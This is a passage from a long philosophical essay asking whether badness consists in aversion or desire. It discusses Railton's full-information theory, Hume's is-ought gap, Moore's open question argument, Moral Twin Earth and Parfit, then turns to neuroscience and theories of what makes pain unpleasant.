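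This makes Railton's theory an unusual version of the constitution claim, if it is one at all. He calls himself a realist, meaning that Lonnie's good doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it is. But the facts that make something good for Lonnie are those that would lead a fully informed Lonnie to want it for himself, so his good still depends on what he is disposed to want. This realism is weaker than the kind that makes value completely independent of evaluative attitudes.

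Railton also thinks that people can learn what is good for them without understanding why. Lonnie gives in, drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several lukewarm bottles because the taste reminds him of home, and wakes up the next morning feeling much better. After a few more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never find out why they help. Railton concludes that what is good for a person can help explain what he later wants. He admits that the process is unreliable, and that someone can live a whole life without discovering some of his most basic interests. It can fail badly with cigarettes, which relieve a craving within minutes but cause cancer decades later.

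Lonnie is an easy case because he wants to settle his stomach, and milk is the wrong way to do it. Dewey could explain this mistake, and so could a hedonist, who would point out that clear fluids will make Lonnie feel better. Railton's theory needs to work for things that people want for their own sake, where idealising is much harder.

### Advice from a stranger

A woman deciding whether to enter a convent or become a jazz singer might think she could choose well if she knew what both lives were like. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) describes the common thought that people could evaluate their options if they had enough information about them at once. But some of the relevant knowledge seems to require being a certain kind of person. The quiet of the convent may feel one way to a woman who has never known anything else and another to one who remembers ten years of nightclubs,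 so it is not obvious that anyone could know both experiences fully.

Even if someone could become fully informed, she might be very unlike the woman who has to choose. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because it removes limitations that help shape what people can value. An adviser who had vividly imagined thousands of lives might find both the convent and the jazz club trivial.

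This would be awkward for a theory based on desire. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that such theories are appealing partly because they avoid a problem of alienation, which is that if a person's good need not be connected to her own motives, it is unclear why she should take an interest in it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* also traces these theories to the intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. If the adviser is a stranger to her, a desire-based theory faces the same problem.

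Railton's version has a good reply to much of this. The adviser considers what to want if she were going to be this particular woman, with this woman's tastes and limits, rather than what she would enjoy herself. In the same way, a father with no interest in sandcastles can want his daughter to finish hers. Railton concedes that the adviser may be psychologically unable to set her own desires aside completely. He treats this as a measurement problem, like the way asking people about their preferences can change them. The comparison helps only if there is a definite fact about what the adviser would want without interference from her own desires, and critics doubt that there is.

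Their doubt is stronger when different routes lead to the same information. For example, twin brothers might both be thinking of joining the army. One spends a month in a hospital for wounded soldiers and then reads memoirs about comradeship, which strike him as sentimental. The other reads the memoirs first, and at the hospital he sees the injuries as a sacrifice for something noble. They now know the same facts, but only the second wants to enlist. The form of the information can matter as much as the order. David Velleman argued against Richard Brandt, whose work on rational desire influenced Railton, that people can represent the same fact in different ways, and that these representations may move them differently.

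Railton offers two replies, and he says that each depends on a "big if". First, a small change in belief would have a fairly definite effect on someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for instance, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Someone could become fully informed through a long series of such small changes, so the final result will be definite as long as their order doesn't matter. But in the twins' case it does. Second, Railton observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, which suggests that a person's beliefs, taken together, might determine his desires. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who share beliefs often share an upbringing too, and because desires sometimes influence beliefs.

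A more modest reply seems better. Railton allows that several different things may be equally good for a person, so his theory doesn't need a single answer to every question. A defender can go further and call a desire mistaken when every reasonable way of becoming informed would remove it. Lonnie's craving for milk is mistaken in this sense, because he would lose it whichever facts he learned first. The desire to enlist may survive some ways of becoming informed but not others, in which case the theory implies that neither twin is mistaken.

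### Choosing the conditions

A defender of the modest reply still has to explain which ways of becoming informed are reasonable. Railton's adviser has knowledge that is vivid as well as complete. Suppose a man who needs a heart operation watches a film of one and is so horrified that he decides to refuse. His daughter thinks the vivid images have distorted his judgement. But when a drunk driver watches a film of a crash and hands over his keys, most people think the vivid images have improved his judgement. Both films are accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference. We seem to approve of vividness when it leads people towards what we already think is good.

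A defender could say that a method of idealising a person is correct if the idealised person would approve of it. But twins idealised by different methods may each approve of the one used on them, and choosing between the two requires already knowing which method is correct. The defender could instead appeal to the person's *actual* preferences about how to change, but then the standard for correcting desires rests on an uncorrected desire. The remaining option is that some ways of changing a person's desires are better whatever anyone wants. That may be true, but then at least one fact about value does not come from desire.

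Railton's best answer starts from how people already treat their own desires. Someone who wonders whether she ought to want something often worries that she knows too little about it, or that a few striking features have captivated her. She would worry less if she learned that she would still want herself to want it when fully informed. If she learned the opposite, she would probably hesitate to act on the desire. Railton accepts that logic may not require this response, and says that naturalistic theories take such psychological facts as basic. This answer gives good support for requiring information about what a thing is and what it will lead to, because almost everyone wants to know that much before choosing. It gives less support for requiring any particular degree of vividness, calm or imagination, since people differ over how much of these they would trust.

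Dale Dorsey argues that the core of subjectivism, the view that a person's good depends on her own attitudes, does require idealising those attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. He thinks both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. Using idealisation to find out what a person already cares about is much easier to defend than using it to work out what she would care about after an enormous change, although the first use can correct fewer desires.

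Brax (2009), in *Hedonism as the Explanation of Value*, rejects the usual idealisation because it misses what is plausible about preference theories. He began by thinking that only preferences about our own experiences track value, because we can always be wrong about external facts but have privileged access to what we are experiencing. This led him to a form of hedonism, which removes many errors at once but has serious drawbacks. Santayana had already noticed that people are bad at judging experiences they are not having at the time, and most choices concern those experiences. Many desires are also not about the desirer's experiences at all. The brother at sea wanted his sister to be alive, and merely continuing to believe that she was would not have satisfied him.

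### Three smokers

Some theories base value on what a person would want if better informed. On any such theory, a smoker's desire for cigarettes can be mistaken if he has never heard that they cause cancer and would give them up if he knew. The desire to marry the wrong man can be mistaken in the same way. A person can also be mistaken in lacking a desire, such as someone who would love pineapple but has never thought of trying it.

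A smoker who can quote the statistics but has never pictured what they mean is a harder case. A week on a cancer ward might change his mind, but his desire to smoke is mistaken only if he would see something there that he had missed. If the experience would merely frighten him, the theory has no grounds for correcting him. Defenders of idealisation have to argue for one of these descriptions without relying on the claim that smoking is bad.

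Finally, imagine a smoker who nursed his father through lung cancer. He knows the odds and has thought hard about his own children, his other plans and the way he is likely to die. He still wants to smoke, and no further fact would change his mind, however he learned it. On Railton's account, he is not mistaken about his own good. On the same account, a cruel man with consistent, well-informed aims might not be mistaken about his own good either.

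## The gap between fact and value

Someone could learn everything that the well-informed smoker wants, and everything he would want with more information, and still ask, without sounding confused, whether smoking is good for him. David Hume and G. E. Moore both famously argued that facts of this kind leave questions of value unsettled, but Hume was concerned with whether conclusions about value follow from facts, while Moore was concerned with what the word "good" means and which property it stands for.

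People often merge the two arguments under the name "naturalistic fallacy". *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, on the online index PhilPapers, lists three claims that go by that name: that moral concepts can be defined in natural terms, that moral properties are identical with natural ones, and that an "ought" can follow from premises containing only "is". A person can accept one of these and reject the others. In its bluntest form, the constitution claim is that being bad is being the object of aversion, and the two arguments apply to it in different ways.

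### Hume on "is" and "ought"

At the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume complains about writers on morals. They begin by reasoning in the ordinary way about God or human affairs, using "is" and "is not". Then suddenly every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not". Hume thinks that "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers should explain how they deduced it from relations that are entirely different, which "seems altogether inconceivable". Philosophers usually expand the remark into an argument like this:

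1. The premises state only what is the case.
2. The conclusion states that something is good or bad, or that someone ought to do something.
3. A conclusion does not follow logically from premises if it introduces a relation they don't contain.
4. So the conclusion does not follow from these premises alone.

The third step has some trick exceptions. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But this conclusion would follow whatever came after the "or", and it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone.

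By Hume's argument, "the burn is bad" does not follow from "the cook is averse to her burn". It does follow if we add the premise "being bad is being the object of aversion". Hume's argument establishes only that anyone who reasons from aversion to badness relies on this premise, or one like it, and needs grounds for it. It does not refute the premise. Similarly, "there is water in the glass" does not logically imply "there is H2O in the glass" unless we add that water is H2O, even though there is only one liquid in the glass.

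Hume must have thought that value has something to do with natural facts, since he calls the disapproval people feel at a murder a matter of fact. He is arguing against moralists who think that reason alone can perceive right and wrong in the relations between things. His counterexample is an oak whose seed grows into a sapling that eventually overtops and kills it. Like a man who murders his father, the sapling destroys its parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. If someone objects that the man chose to kill, Hume replies that choice is only a different cause of the same relations.

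A man who murders his father knows whom he is killing, while a sapling that kills its parent tree knows nothing. That knowledge is a relation between the murderer's mind and his victim, so the two cases don't involve all the same relations. But "he knew it was his father" is one more statement of fact, and "it was wrong" doesn't follow from it by logic alone.

### Moore's open question

Moore's argument comes from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thinks that goodness is simple, with no parts for a definition to list, and he compares it to yellow. He grants that certain vibrations of light accompany everything yellow, but denies that they are what we mean by "yellow". Similarly, everything good may have some other property in common, such as being pleasant. Moore calls the mistake of thinking that naming this other property defines goodness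 the "naturalistic fallacy".

To show that it is a mistake, he invites readers to take any proposed definition and ask whether the thing so defined is good. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, sets out the premises that the argument needs. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. For any natural property X, "Are X things good?" is an open question, meaning that someone can understand all the words and still doubt the answer.
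2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any expression for a natural property.
4. Expressions with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

The same argument applies to "bad". Suppose a father is strongly averse to his daughter's marrying a foreigner. He can seriously ask whether the marriage would be bad. If "bad" meant "the object of aversion", he would be asking whether he is averse to what he is averse to, and he plainly isn't asking that. The two expressions therefore differ in meaning (step three), and badness is not the property of being an object of aversion, or any other natural property (step five).

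A defender could reply that he is wondering whether *other* people are averse to the marriage, or whether his own aversion would survive reflection. Moore anticipates a version of this reply when he considers the definition of "good" as "that which we desire to desire". He says we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing. On this definition, we would be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, and he thinks nobody has anything so complicated in mind.

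Moore did not name the person who held this view, but Pigden identifies him as Bertrand Russell. In 1897 Russell read a paper to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge, in which he defined the good in terms of the desires we desire to have and concluded that ethics is a branch of empirical psychology. Moore persuaded him to abandon this view, though not permanently. In 1989 David Lewis defended a similar theory, on which values are what we are ideally disposed to desire to desire. According to someone who was there, Lewis introduced it by joking that he was the person Moore had warned the audience against.

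Pigden also finds a separate argument in Moore's chapter. Suppose a moralist tells people to avoid whatever they are averse to, because it is bad, and then defends this by saying that "bad" just means "the object of aversion". His reason amounts to "avoid what you are averse to, because you are averse to it". He can't both make the principle true by definition and use it as a reason for acting. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, thinks Moore's case as a whole exposes this kind of inconsistency in some naturalists but doesn't disprove naturalism. Pigden adds that the argument doesn't apply to Russell or Lewis, who wanted to explain why believing that a thing is good tends to motivate people, not to urge anyone to pursue what they desire to desire. A definition can help explain this even if it recommends nothing.

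### Does Moore assume what he needs to prove?

In a 1939 article, William Frankena objected to Moore's use of the word "fallacy". Moore accuses his opponents of treating two properties as one. But someone who defines badness as being the object of aversion thinks there is only one property, with two names. If the definition is correct, that person has confused nothing, so Moore has to show that it is wrong before he can call it a fallacy.

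Frankena is right that the label "naturalistic fallacy" proves nothing. It is less clear that his objection damages the open question argument, which is supposed to supply the missing proof. Pigden denies that this argument begs the question. Its evidence is that people who understand both a value term and its proposed natural definition have real doubts about whether the two apply to the same things. This evidence is strong for plain aversion, since anyone with a phobia of harmless spiders can feel the difference between shrinking from a thing and thinking it bad. But Moore's first premise covers every natural property, and he tested only a few. A longer definition might describe what a person would shun after years of vivid and complete information, and few people could keep it in mind clearly enough to be sure that the question stays open.

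The second premise, that sameness of meaning is evident on reflection, also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes an objection based on the "paradox of analysis". If a definition captures everything in a concept, it should look like a tautology, so it is hard to see how anyone could learn from it. Yet people do learn from definitions. A child can sort circles from ovals for years before a teacher tells her that a circle is all the points at the same distance from a centre, and she may have to think before she agrees. So a question can feel open even when the definition is correct.

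Pigden believes a weaker premise would be enough. He borrows it from Saul Kripke, who argued that "Aristotle" cannot mean "the teacher of Alexander", because then anyone who understood the name could know without consulting any history that Aristotle taught Alexander. Likewise, if "good" meant "what we desire to desire", people should be able to discover, just by thinking, that what we desire to desire is good. It seems they can't. This version is harder to answer, but its conclusion is only about meaning. Similarly, the abstract of *The Semantic Naturalist Fallacy* reports a consensus that Moore failed to refute every kind of moral naturalism, while philosophers often uphold his argument against the kind that relies on analysing moral words.

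### Identities that people discover

A farmer in 1700 could understand the word "water" without knowing what water was made of, and he could sensibly have doubted that it was a compound of two gases. Chemists later showed by experiment that it is. "Water" and "H2O" still differ in meaning, but they stand for the same stuff, so Moore's fourth premise, that different meanings require different properties, looks false. Pigden credits Bob Durrant with noticing in 1970 that Moore needs this premise, and traces the premise to the theory that a predicate's meaning is the property it stands for. The same reply applies to Moore's own example of yellow. Even if "yellow" doesn't mean anything about light, yellow could still turn out to be a way of reflecting it.

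Richard Boyd used this idea to defend moral realism in the 1980s. On his view, "good" refers to whatever property regulates our use of the word over time, so that what people say about good things tends to become roughly true of that property. His candidate is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, physical recreation and control over one's own life, together with the social and psychological conditions that help them support one another. In *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, Brogaard and Slote (2022) attribute three claims to Boyd's school, Cornell realism: moral properties are natural kinds, they are identical with functional properties or depend on them, and these functional properties causally regulate our use of moral words. They reject the combination but think another kind of naturalistic realism can succeed. Railton also defends his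 informed-adviser theory by what it explains, rather than as an account of what people already mean by "good".

"Being bad is being the object of aversion" could be a discovered identity, like "water is H2O", but it would need similar explanatory support. The composition of water explains its boiling point and why an electric current splits it into two gases. Aversion explains much of how people use "bad", including why they apply it so readily to pain. It explains less well why people call the old chicken bad to eat even for someone with no sense of smell and no aversion to it. Boyd's appeal to needs explains that case better. The reply from discovered identities therefore allows for the constitution claim, but also for several rivals that fit the evidence at least as well.

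Discovering what a thing is can also destroy belief in it. Railton contrasts water with "polywater", a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the 1960s. People still believed in water after learning that it is H2O, but they stopped believing in polywater after learning that it was ordinary water with impurities from badly washed glassware. If badness turned out to be nothing more than aversion, some people would conclude that they now understood badness, and others that nothing had ever been bad.

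### A ground without a definition

A third reply accepts most of what Moore says about the word "good" and still makes value depend on desire. A law may be in force because parliament passed it, but "in force" doesn't mean "passed by parliament", and laws were also in force under kings who had no parliament. In the same way, the burn could be bad *because* the cook is averse to it, even if badness and aversion are different properties.

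In *La filosofía moral de Jorge Santayana*, John Lachs explains that Santayana agrees with Moore that goodness is an indefinable, non-natural quality, but denies that it is therefore unconditional. Green is also indefinable, at least in the sense that no description can replace seeing it, yet a thing looks green only to certain eyes in certain light. On his view, a thing is likewise good only under certain conditions, and the main one is that some creature takes a positive interest in it. Strictly speaking, "X is good" is short for "X is good for Y".

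On Lachs's reading, this interest is a standing disposition of the organism and need not be conscious, which helps explain why some questions about value stay open. Lachs describes a thirsty sailor who enjoys drinking methyl alcohol and will go blind in two weeks. The drink satisfies an impulse and is to that extent good, but the blindness will frustrate wider and more lasting interests. When the sailor asks whether the drink is good, he can be asking about all his interests, and his craving doesn't settle the answer. Moore would say that the question remains open even after the sailor has counted all of them. Santayana can agree that the meaning of "good" leaves the question open, since he never offered a definition of the word.

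According to Lachs, this is how Santayana gives ideals a natural basis without committing the naturalistic fallacy. But he thinks Santayana fails to explain the most important part, which is why a tendency in the body should appear to the mind as an obligation. Santayana's only answer is that it does happen, so it must be possible. Lachs accepts the inference but says it leaves the mystery unsolved. He thinks naturalists who cannot explain how the natural gives rise to the ideal will have to give up their position.

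That is too strict as a general rule. People had good reason to believe that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how. But they could observe the bark and the relief separately, whereas nobody can observe a thing's goodness separately to check that it comes and goes with somebody's interest. The claim that goodness depends on interest therefore needs support from cases and arguments, and until it has that support, Lachs's complaint has some merit.

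Russell later wrote that reading *Winds of Doctrine*, which contains Santayana's reply to him and Moore, had "partly" led him to stop believing in an indefinable good. Ruja, in *Russell on the Meaning of "Good"*, notes that Russell never said which of Santayana's criticisms had persuaded him, or what else had.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O, and the people there call it "water". When a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and a local says "water is not H2O", they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids.

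In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted this story to test theories like Boyd's. On their Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to assess conduct and decide how to act, but a different property causally regulates their use of these words. In one version, the property on Earth concerns the consequences of actions, and the one on Moral Twin Earth concerns conformity to certain duties. The difference arises because the twins are more prone to guilt than we are and less prone to sympathy. If causal regulation fixed the meaning of moral words as it does for "water", a human and a twin who argued about whether it was right to break a promise to save a stranger would simply mean different things by "right". Horgan and Timmons think it obvious that the two would be disagreeing about what to do.

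Now suppose that aversion regulates how humans use the word "bad", while bodily damage regulates how the twins use it. A human says that an agonising but harmless headache is bad. A twin denies this and refuses to give the human aspirin. This looks like a genuine dispute.

Santayana seems to face the same difficulty even in disputes on Earth. If "bad" always means "bad for someone", two people who argue about whether torture is bad may both be right. He accepts this result and compares them to two men on opposite sides of the globe who point in opposite directions and each call theirs "up". The comparison works well for the vulture and the carcass, but it is much harder to accept for a torturer and his victim.

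There are at least two ways to resist Horgan and Timmons. One is to say that people can disagree without contradicting each other. If one passenger wants the train window open and another wants it shut, they are in conflict even though both describe their wishes accurately. The other is to say that the use of moral words in deciding how to act determines what they refer to. Humans and twins would then be talking about the same property, and one side would be wrong about it. Both replies are reasonable, but each gives up the simple view that "good" refers to a property in just the way "water" does. Horgan and Timmons don't take their story as evidence for non-natural properties, which they also reject.

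### Parfit's burning hotel

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit objected to identifying normative facts with natural facts of any kind. In his example, your hotel is on fire, and you will die unless you jump into the canal below. A naturalist might say that the fact that you ought to jump is the same as the fact that jumping would do most to fulfil your informed desires. Parfit answers that a fact about what would fulfil your desires is psychological and causal, and so too different in kind to be the fact that you ought to jump. He compares the proposal to the claim that rivers are sonnets, which we can rule out without investigating rivers.

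Parfit also replies to the example of water, using heat as his own example. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as the property, whichever it is, that melts solids and causes certain sensations. Their concept had a gap for science to fill, but it also limited what could fill the gap, since heat could never have turned out to be a shade of blue. Parfit thinks that the concept of what we ought to do has no gap that a natural property could fill.

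Applied to aversion, the objection is that "she is averse to it" describes the cook's psychology, whereas "it is bad", in the sense that matters, implies that there is a reason to prevent it. Many people find this convincing, but much of its force comes from a difference between two thoughts, which doesn't always indicate a difference between facts. John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had kept pushing his trolley while he thought "That shopper is making a mess", and he stopped to rearrange the bag when he thought "I am making a mess". His behaviour changed, although arguably he had learned no new fact about the sugar or the shopper. A naturalist can say that "I ought to jump" is a way of thinking about an ordinary fact, and that its role in decision makes it special.

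Parfit could answer that this explains why the thought *moves* people, but that he was asking what gives them a reason. Here the two sides are close to just stating different convictions. Brax noticed that value and subjective experience both tend to resist reduction to natural, functional terms, and wondered whether they are partly the same problem. If so, some of the apparent gap in the case of the burn may come from the feeling of pain, which physical descriptions also seem to leave out.

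### What the arguments rule out

Hume's argument rules out inferring values from facts alone. Someone who shows that every healthy animal avoids injury, and concludes with no further premise that injury is bad, has left out a step. A premise linking badness to aversion could supply that step, and Hume's argument leaves open whether it is true.

Moore's argument, on its strongest reading, rules out aversion as the meaning of "bad". Badness and aversion could still be the same property, unless a difference in meaning always brings a difference in property. The case of water suggests that it doesn't, since "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment challenges one explanation of how "bad" could refer to aversion without meaning it, namely that aversion regulates our use of the word.

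Only Parfit's objection, if it succeeds, shows that being bad and being an object of aversion are different properties. Even then, the burn might be bad because the cook is averse to it. Parfit himself thinks that natural facts give us reasons, as the fact that jumping would save your life gives you a reason to jump, so he can't object to badness simply because it depends on a natural fact. He would have to argue that aversion is the wrong fact for it to depend on, which is a question about particular cases. But if badness is a further property that aversion brings with it, as Lachs's Santayana believes, the naturalist has to explain how that property belongs to the world the sciences study.

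## What makes pain unpleasant

Whether the cook's burn is bad because she is averse to it depends partly on what the experience consists of. She could tell a doctor, without complaining, that the pain is in her left palm, that it stings, that it began when she touched the pan, and that it is sharper than the pain of last week's burn. These are the sensory features of her pain. The burn also feels awful, and this is its unpleasantness, or negative valence.

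Many unpleasant sensations aren't pains, though most people never have a reason to separate pain from unpleasantness. *Can they Feel?* (Graham 2018) quotes the International Association for the Study of Pain, which defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to real or possible damage to the body. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2006) imagines a torturer called Tina who makes her victims wear itchy wool next to the skin, feeds them rotten food until they are nauseous, and holds their heads under water, but never causes anything that strictly counts as pain. Nobody would think this excuses her, and Heathwood concludes that moral rules against inflicting pain are really about unpleasantness.

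It is less obvious that pain can occur without being unpleasant, but several kinds of evidence suggest that it can.

### Pain that people don't mind

People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, say that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them. According to Bain's *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), when someone sticks a pin into such a patient's hand, he may laugh or offer the other side of his hand. In 1988 the neurologists Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda reported on six such patients. They applied painful stimuli all over the patients' bodies and saw little withdrawal or emotion, although the patients' basic sensation was intact. All six had damage to the insula, a fold of the brain's cortex that receives signals about the state of the body.

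Six patients is a small number, and a lot depends on what they mean by "pain". Someone who has had ordinary pains all his life may keep using the word for a sharp sensation that no longer hurts. The patients also failed to react properly to threatening gestures, so they may have lost something much broader than the unpleasantness of pain.

Some people who take morphine for chronic pain say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. This could mean that the pain has stopped being unpleasant, or that it is as unpleasant as before but they have stopped worrying about it. Bain mentions, as evidence for the second reading, that patients on morphine still want the pain to end.

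Reports after brain surgery have the same ambiguity. In a cingulotomy, a surgeon destroys a small area in or beside the anterior cingulate cortex, usually to treat severe pain that nothing else has relieved. Eldon Foltz and Lowell White published an early series of cases in 1962 and put "relief" in quotation marks in their title, because their patients typically still felt the pain but were less troubled by it. The evidence was mainly what patients told their doctors, and no comparison group had a sham operation. Lobotomy, an older and cruder operation on the frontal lobes, had similar effects. Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, cites the pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall, who found that lobotomised patients said their anguish had gone but still complained loudly about a pinprick or a mild burn. If a pinprick still bothered them, the operation had probably removed the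 dread that builds up around pain but not its immediate unpleasantness.

In *Pain Affect Encoded in Human Anterior Cingulate But Not Somatosensory Cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised healthy volunteers who were susceptible to hypnosis and had them put a hand in painfully hot water. In some trials they suggested that the heat would feel more unpleasant, and in others less. A scanner measured blood flow in the volunteers' brains, and the volunteers rated the intensity and the unpleasantness of the pain separately. Their ratings of unpleasantness rose and fell with the suggestions, but their ratings of intensity stayed about the same. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changed along with the unpleasantness, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps to register where and how strongly something touches the body, did not.

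People under hypnosis may say what the hypnotist has just told them to expect. The scans make this explanation of their reports less likely but don't rule it out, because the anterior cingulate is also active when people pay attention or make an effort. The experiment is good evidence that unpleasantness can vary while intensity stays the same, but it cannot show that unpleasantness can disappear altogether, because the water was always unpleasant to some degree.

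These findings fit a common picture of the brain, which Graham summarises. One network, running through the somatosensory cortex, registers the location, strength and duration of a pain. Another, which includes the anterior cingulate, produces the feeling of aversion and the urge to get away. Studies of experienced meditators complicate this picture. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* (Prueitt, Sezer and Sacchet, 2025) reports that many meditators describe being fully aware of a pain without being distressed by it. When researchers caused them pain, they had less activity than other people in the amygdala and parts of the prefrontal cortex, but more in the anterior cingulate. Prueitt and colleagues call the anterior cingulate central to the emotional side of pain in one passage and group it with the sensory areas in another. They also warn against inferring a mental state from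 activity in a brain area, and their difficulty in classifying the anterior cingulate supports that warning.

### Silencing neurons in mice

Experiments on animals avoid the problem of what people mean by "bother", but they give up self-report altogether. In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues published a study of the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the brain that helps animals learn what to avoid. They recorded from neurons there in freely moving mice, found a group that responded to painful stimuli such as heat and pinpricks, and then silenced those neurons.

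The mice still noticed the stimuli and jerked their paws away, but they spent less time tending the paw afterwards and made fewer attempts to escape. They didn't become generally calmer or lose interest in rewards, so the effect seems to have been fairly specific to pain. Corder and colleagues also found that even a light touch activated the same group of neurons after a nerve injury.

A later study by Corder's laboratory, *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits*, found that morphine acted on neurons in the anterior cingulate of mice with nerve injuries and reduced the same sort of licking and escape behaviour, while reflexes remained. Gene therapy that quietened the opioid-sensitive neurons in that area had a similar effect without morphine.

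The title of Corder's 2019 paper describes the amygdala neurons as encoding "the unpleasantness of pain". That is a reasonable guess, but the change the researchers observed was in behaviour. The stimulus may have stopped feeling unpleasant to the mice, or it may have felt as bad as ever and they had lost the drive to do anything about it. Choosing between these explanations requires a view about how unpleasantness is related to that drive, which philosophers disagree about.

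### What the unpleasantness might be

The intrinsic-feel theory holds that unpleasantness is a feeling present in the experience itself, and that a cook with a burn wants the pain to stop because of that feeling. Heathwood rejects this view. He cannot find any one feeling that toothache, nausea and an itch all share. He also doubts that a mere quality of feeling could explain why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites, since middle C is not the opposite of any other sound. Shelly Kagan once suggested comparing pleasantness to loudness. A trumpet and a drill can both be loud without sharing a note. The comparison helps explain how such different sensations can all be unpleasant, but not why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites, because loudness has no opposite except silence.

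Heathwood thinks that desire unites unpleasant sensations. On his theory, a sensation is unpleasant when the person having it wants, at that moment and for its own sake, not to be having it. The phrase "for its own sake" matters because people sometimes want a nasty sensation for a further reason. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still unpleasant. The theory explains why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites, because wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting not to have it. Heathwood also thinks it lets us compare amounts of pleasure and pain, which would supply the exchange rate that Santayana thought only the will could set.

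The most natural objection is that Heathwood reverses the order of explanation, since people want a pain to stop *because* it is unpleasant. He can account for part of this. If a woman avoids the dentist because the drilling will be unpleasant, then on his view she avoids it because she expects to want it to stop, which is not circular. But once the drilling starts, he has to deny that its unpleasantness explains why she wants it to stop. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but accepts it in order to explain pleasure by something simpler.

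Bain raises a different objection, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Suppose a man is disposed to switch on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't expect to enjoy the music and sees nothing good about having the radios on. Knowing about this disposition might let us predict what he will do, but it would not show us why doing it seemed reasonable to him. Stepping out of a scalding bath, by contrast, makes sense. So Bain argues that if wanting a pain to stop is only a disposition to stop it, the pain's unpleasantness cannot consist in that desire.

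Heathwood can answer that wanting something, in his sense, is more than a disposition, because it involves favouring the thing or giving it a mental "thumbs up". Bain has a second argument against this answer if giving a pain a thumbs down means having the impression that it is bad. In that case the pain would be bad because it seemed bad, so the impression could never be wrong, and Bain doubts that a state that can't be wrong represents anything. A defender of Heathwood should probably say that being against something is a third kind of attitude, neither a bare disposition nor an impression of badness. Bain suspects that any third option would also fail to make sense of our actions, though he doesn't prove it.

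Bain's own theory, evaluativism, is that unpleasant pain is a kind of perception. When you step into a scalding bath, you feel that something is happening to your foot, and the same experience presents the condition of your foot, not the pain, as bad for you. This avoids the problem of impressions that can't be wrong, because the impression is mistaken when, for example, someone with a damaged nerve has agonising pain in a healthy limb.

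Evaluativism also neatly explains how the meaning of an injury might change how unpleasant it is. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher reported that soldiers in hospital after the Anzio landings of 1944 felt less pain than civilians with similar wounds, perhaps because a wound got them away from the fighting. Bain can say that the wound felt less bad *for them*, and so less unpleasant. The example may not support him much, since Wall and Melzack pointed out that people often feel no pain for some time after an injury, even when they have no reason to welcome the injury.

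Colin Klein and Manolo Martínez think that pain is more like an order than a perception. As Prueitt and colleagues explain, Klein takes the content of a pain to be a command to protect a part of the body, and Martínez takes it to be a command to make sure that some bodily damage does not exist. Klein's theory is about pain rather than its unpleasantness. On his view, a pain can motivate a person who accepts her body's authority even if it doesn't feel bad to her, so he needs something further to explain suffering. Martínez thinks the command itself makes the pain unpleasant.

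Prueitt and colleagues accept the idea that pain is a command but think that Klein and Martínez are wrong about what it commands. A woman who stretches a tight hamstring in a yoga class makes the pain worse on purpose and uses it to judge when to stop. Her muscle is tight but not damaged, and she is not protecting her leg by keeping it still. Prueitt and colleagues conclude that pain commands us to *adapt* a part of the body, sometimes by changing it and sometimes by returning it to how it was. This fits stretching better, but a command that she can satisfy by either moving her leg or resting it gives her much less guidance than "protect your leg", and it is harder to say when she has disobeyed it.

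Peter Carruthers offers a theory of valence that covers moods and emotions as well as pain. *Consciousness at sea* (Mikhalevich 2025) describes the three accounts he compares. On the hedonic account, valence is a quality of feeling that is good or bad in itself. On the command account, it is a command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", that varies in force. Carruthers prefers a third account, on which valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature. It does so by degrees and without concepts, much as an experience of a sound represents its loudness. He argues that decision making and learning rely on valence because it carries information about what helps or harms the animal. A defender of the command account would have to add this information to the command, so his own theory is simpler. Mikhalevich replies that the simpler theory isn't always the true one, especially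 about minds.

### Asymbolia and hot chilli

All four theories can explain why the man laughs at the pin. He has the sensation but lacks, depending on the theory, the awful quality, the desire for it to stop, or the impression that the prick is bad for him. Martínez can say that he receives no command. Klein says that he still receives the command but no longer takes it to be addressed to him, much as people with depersonalisation feel detached from their own bodies.

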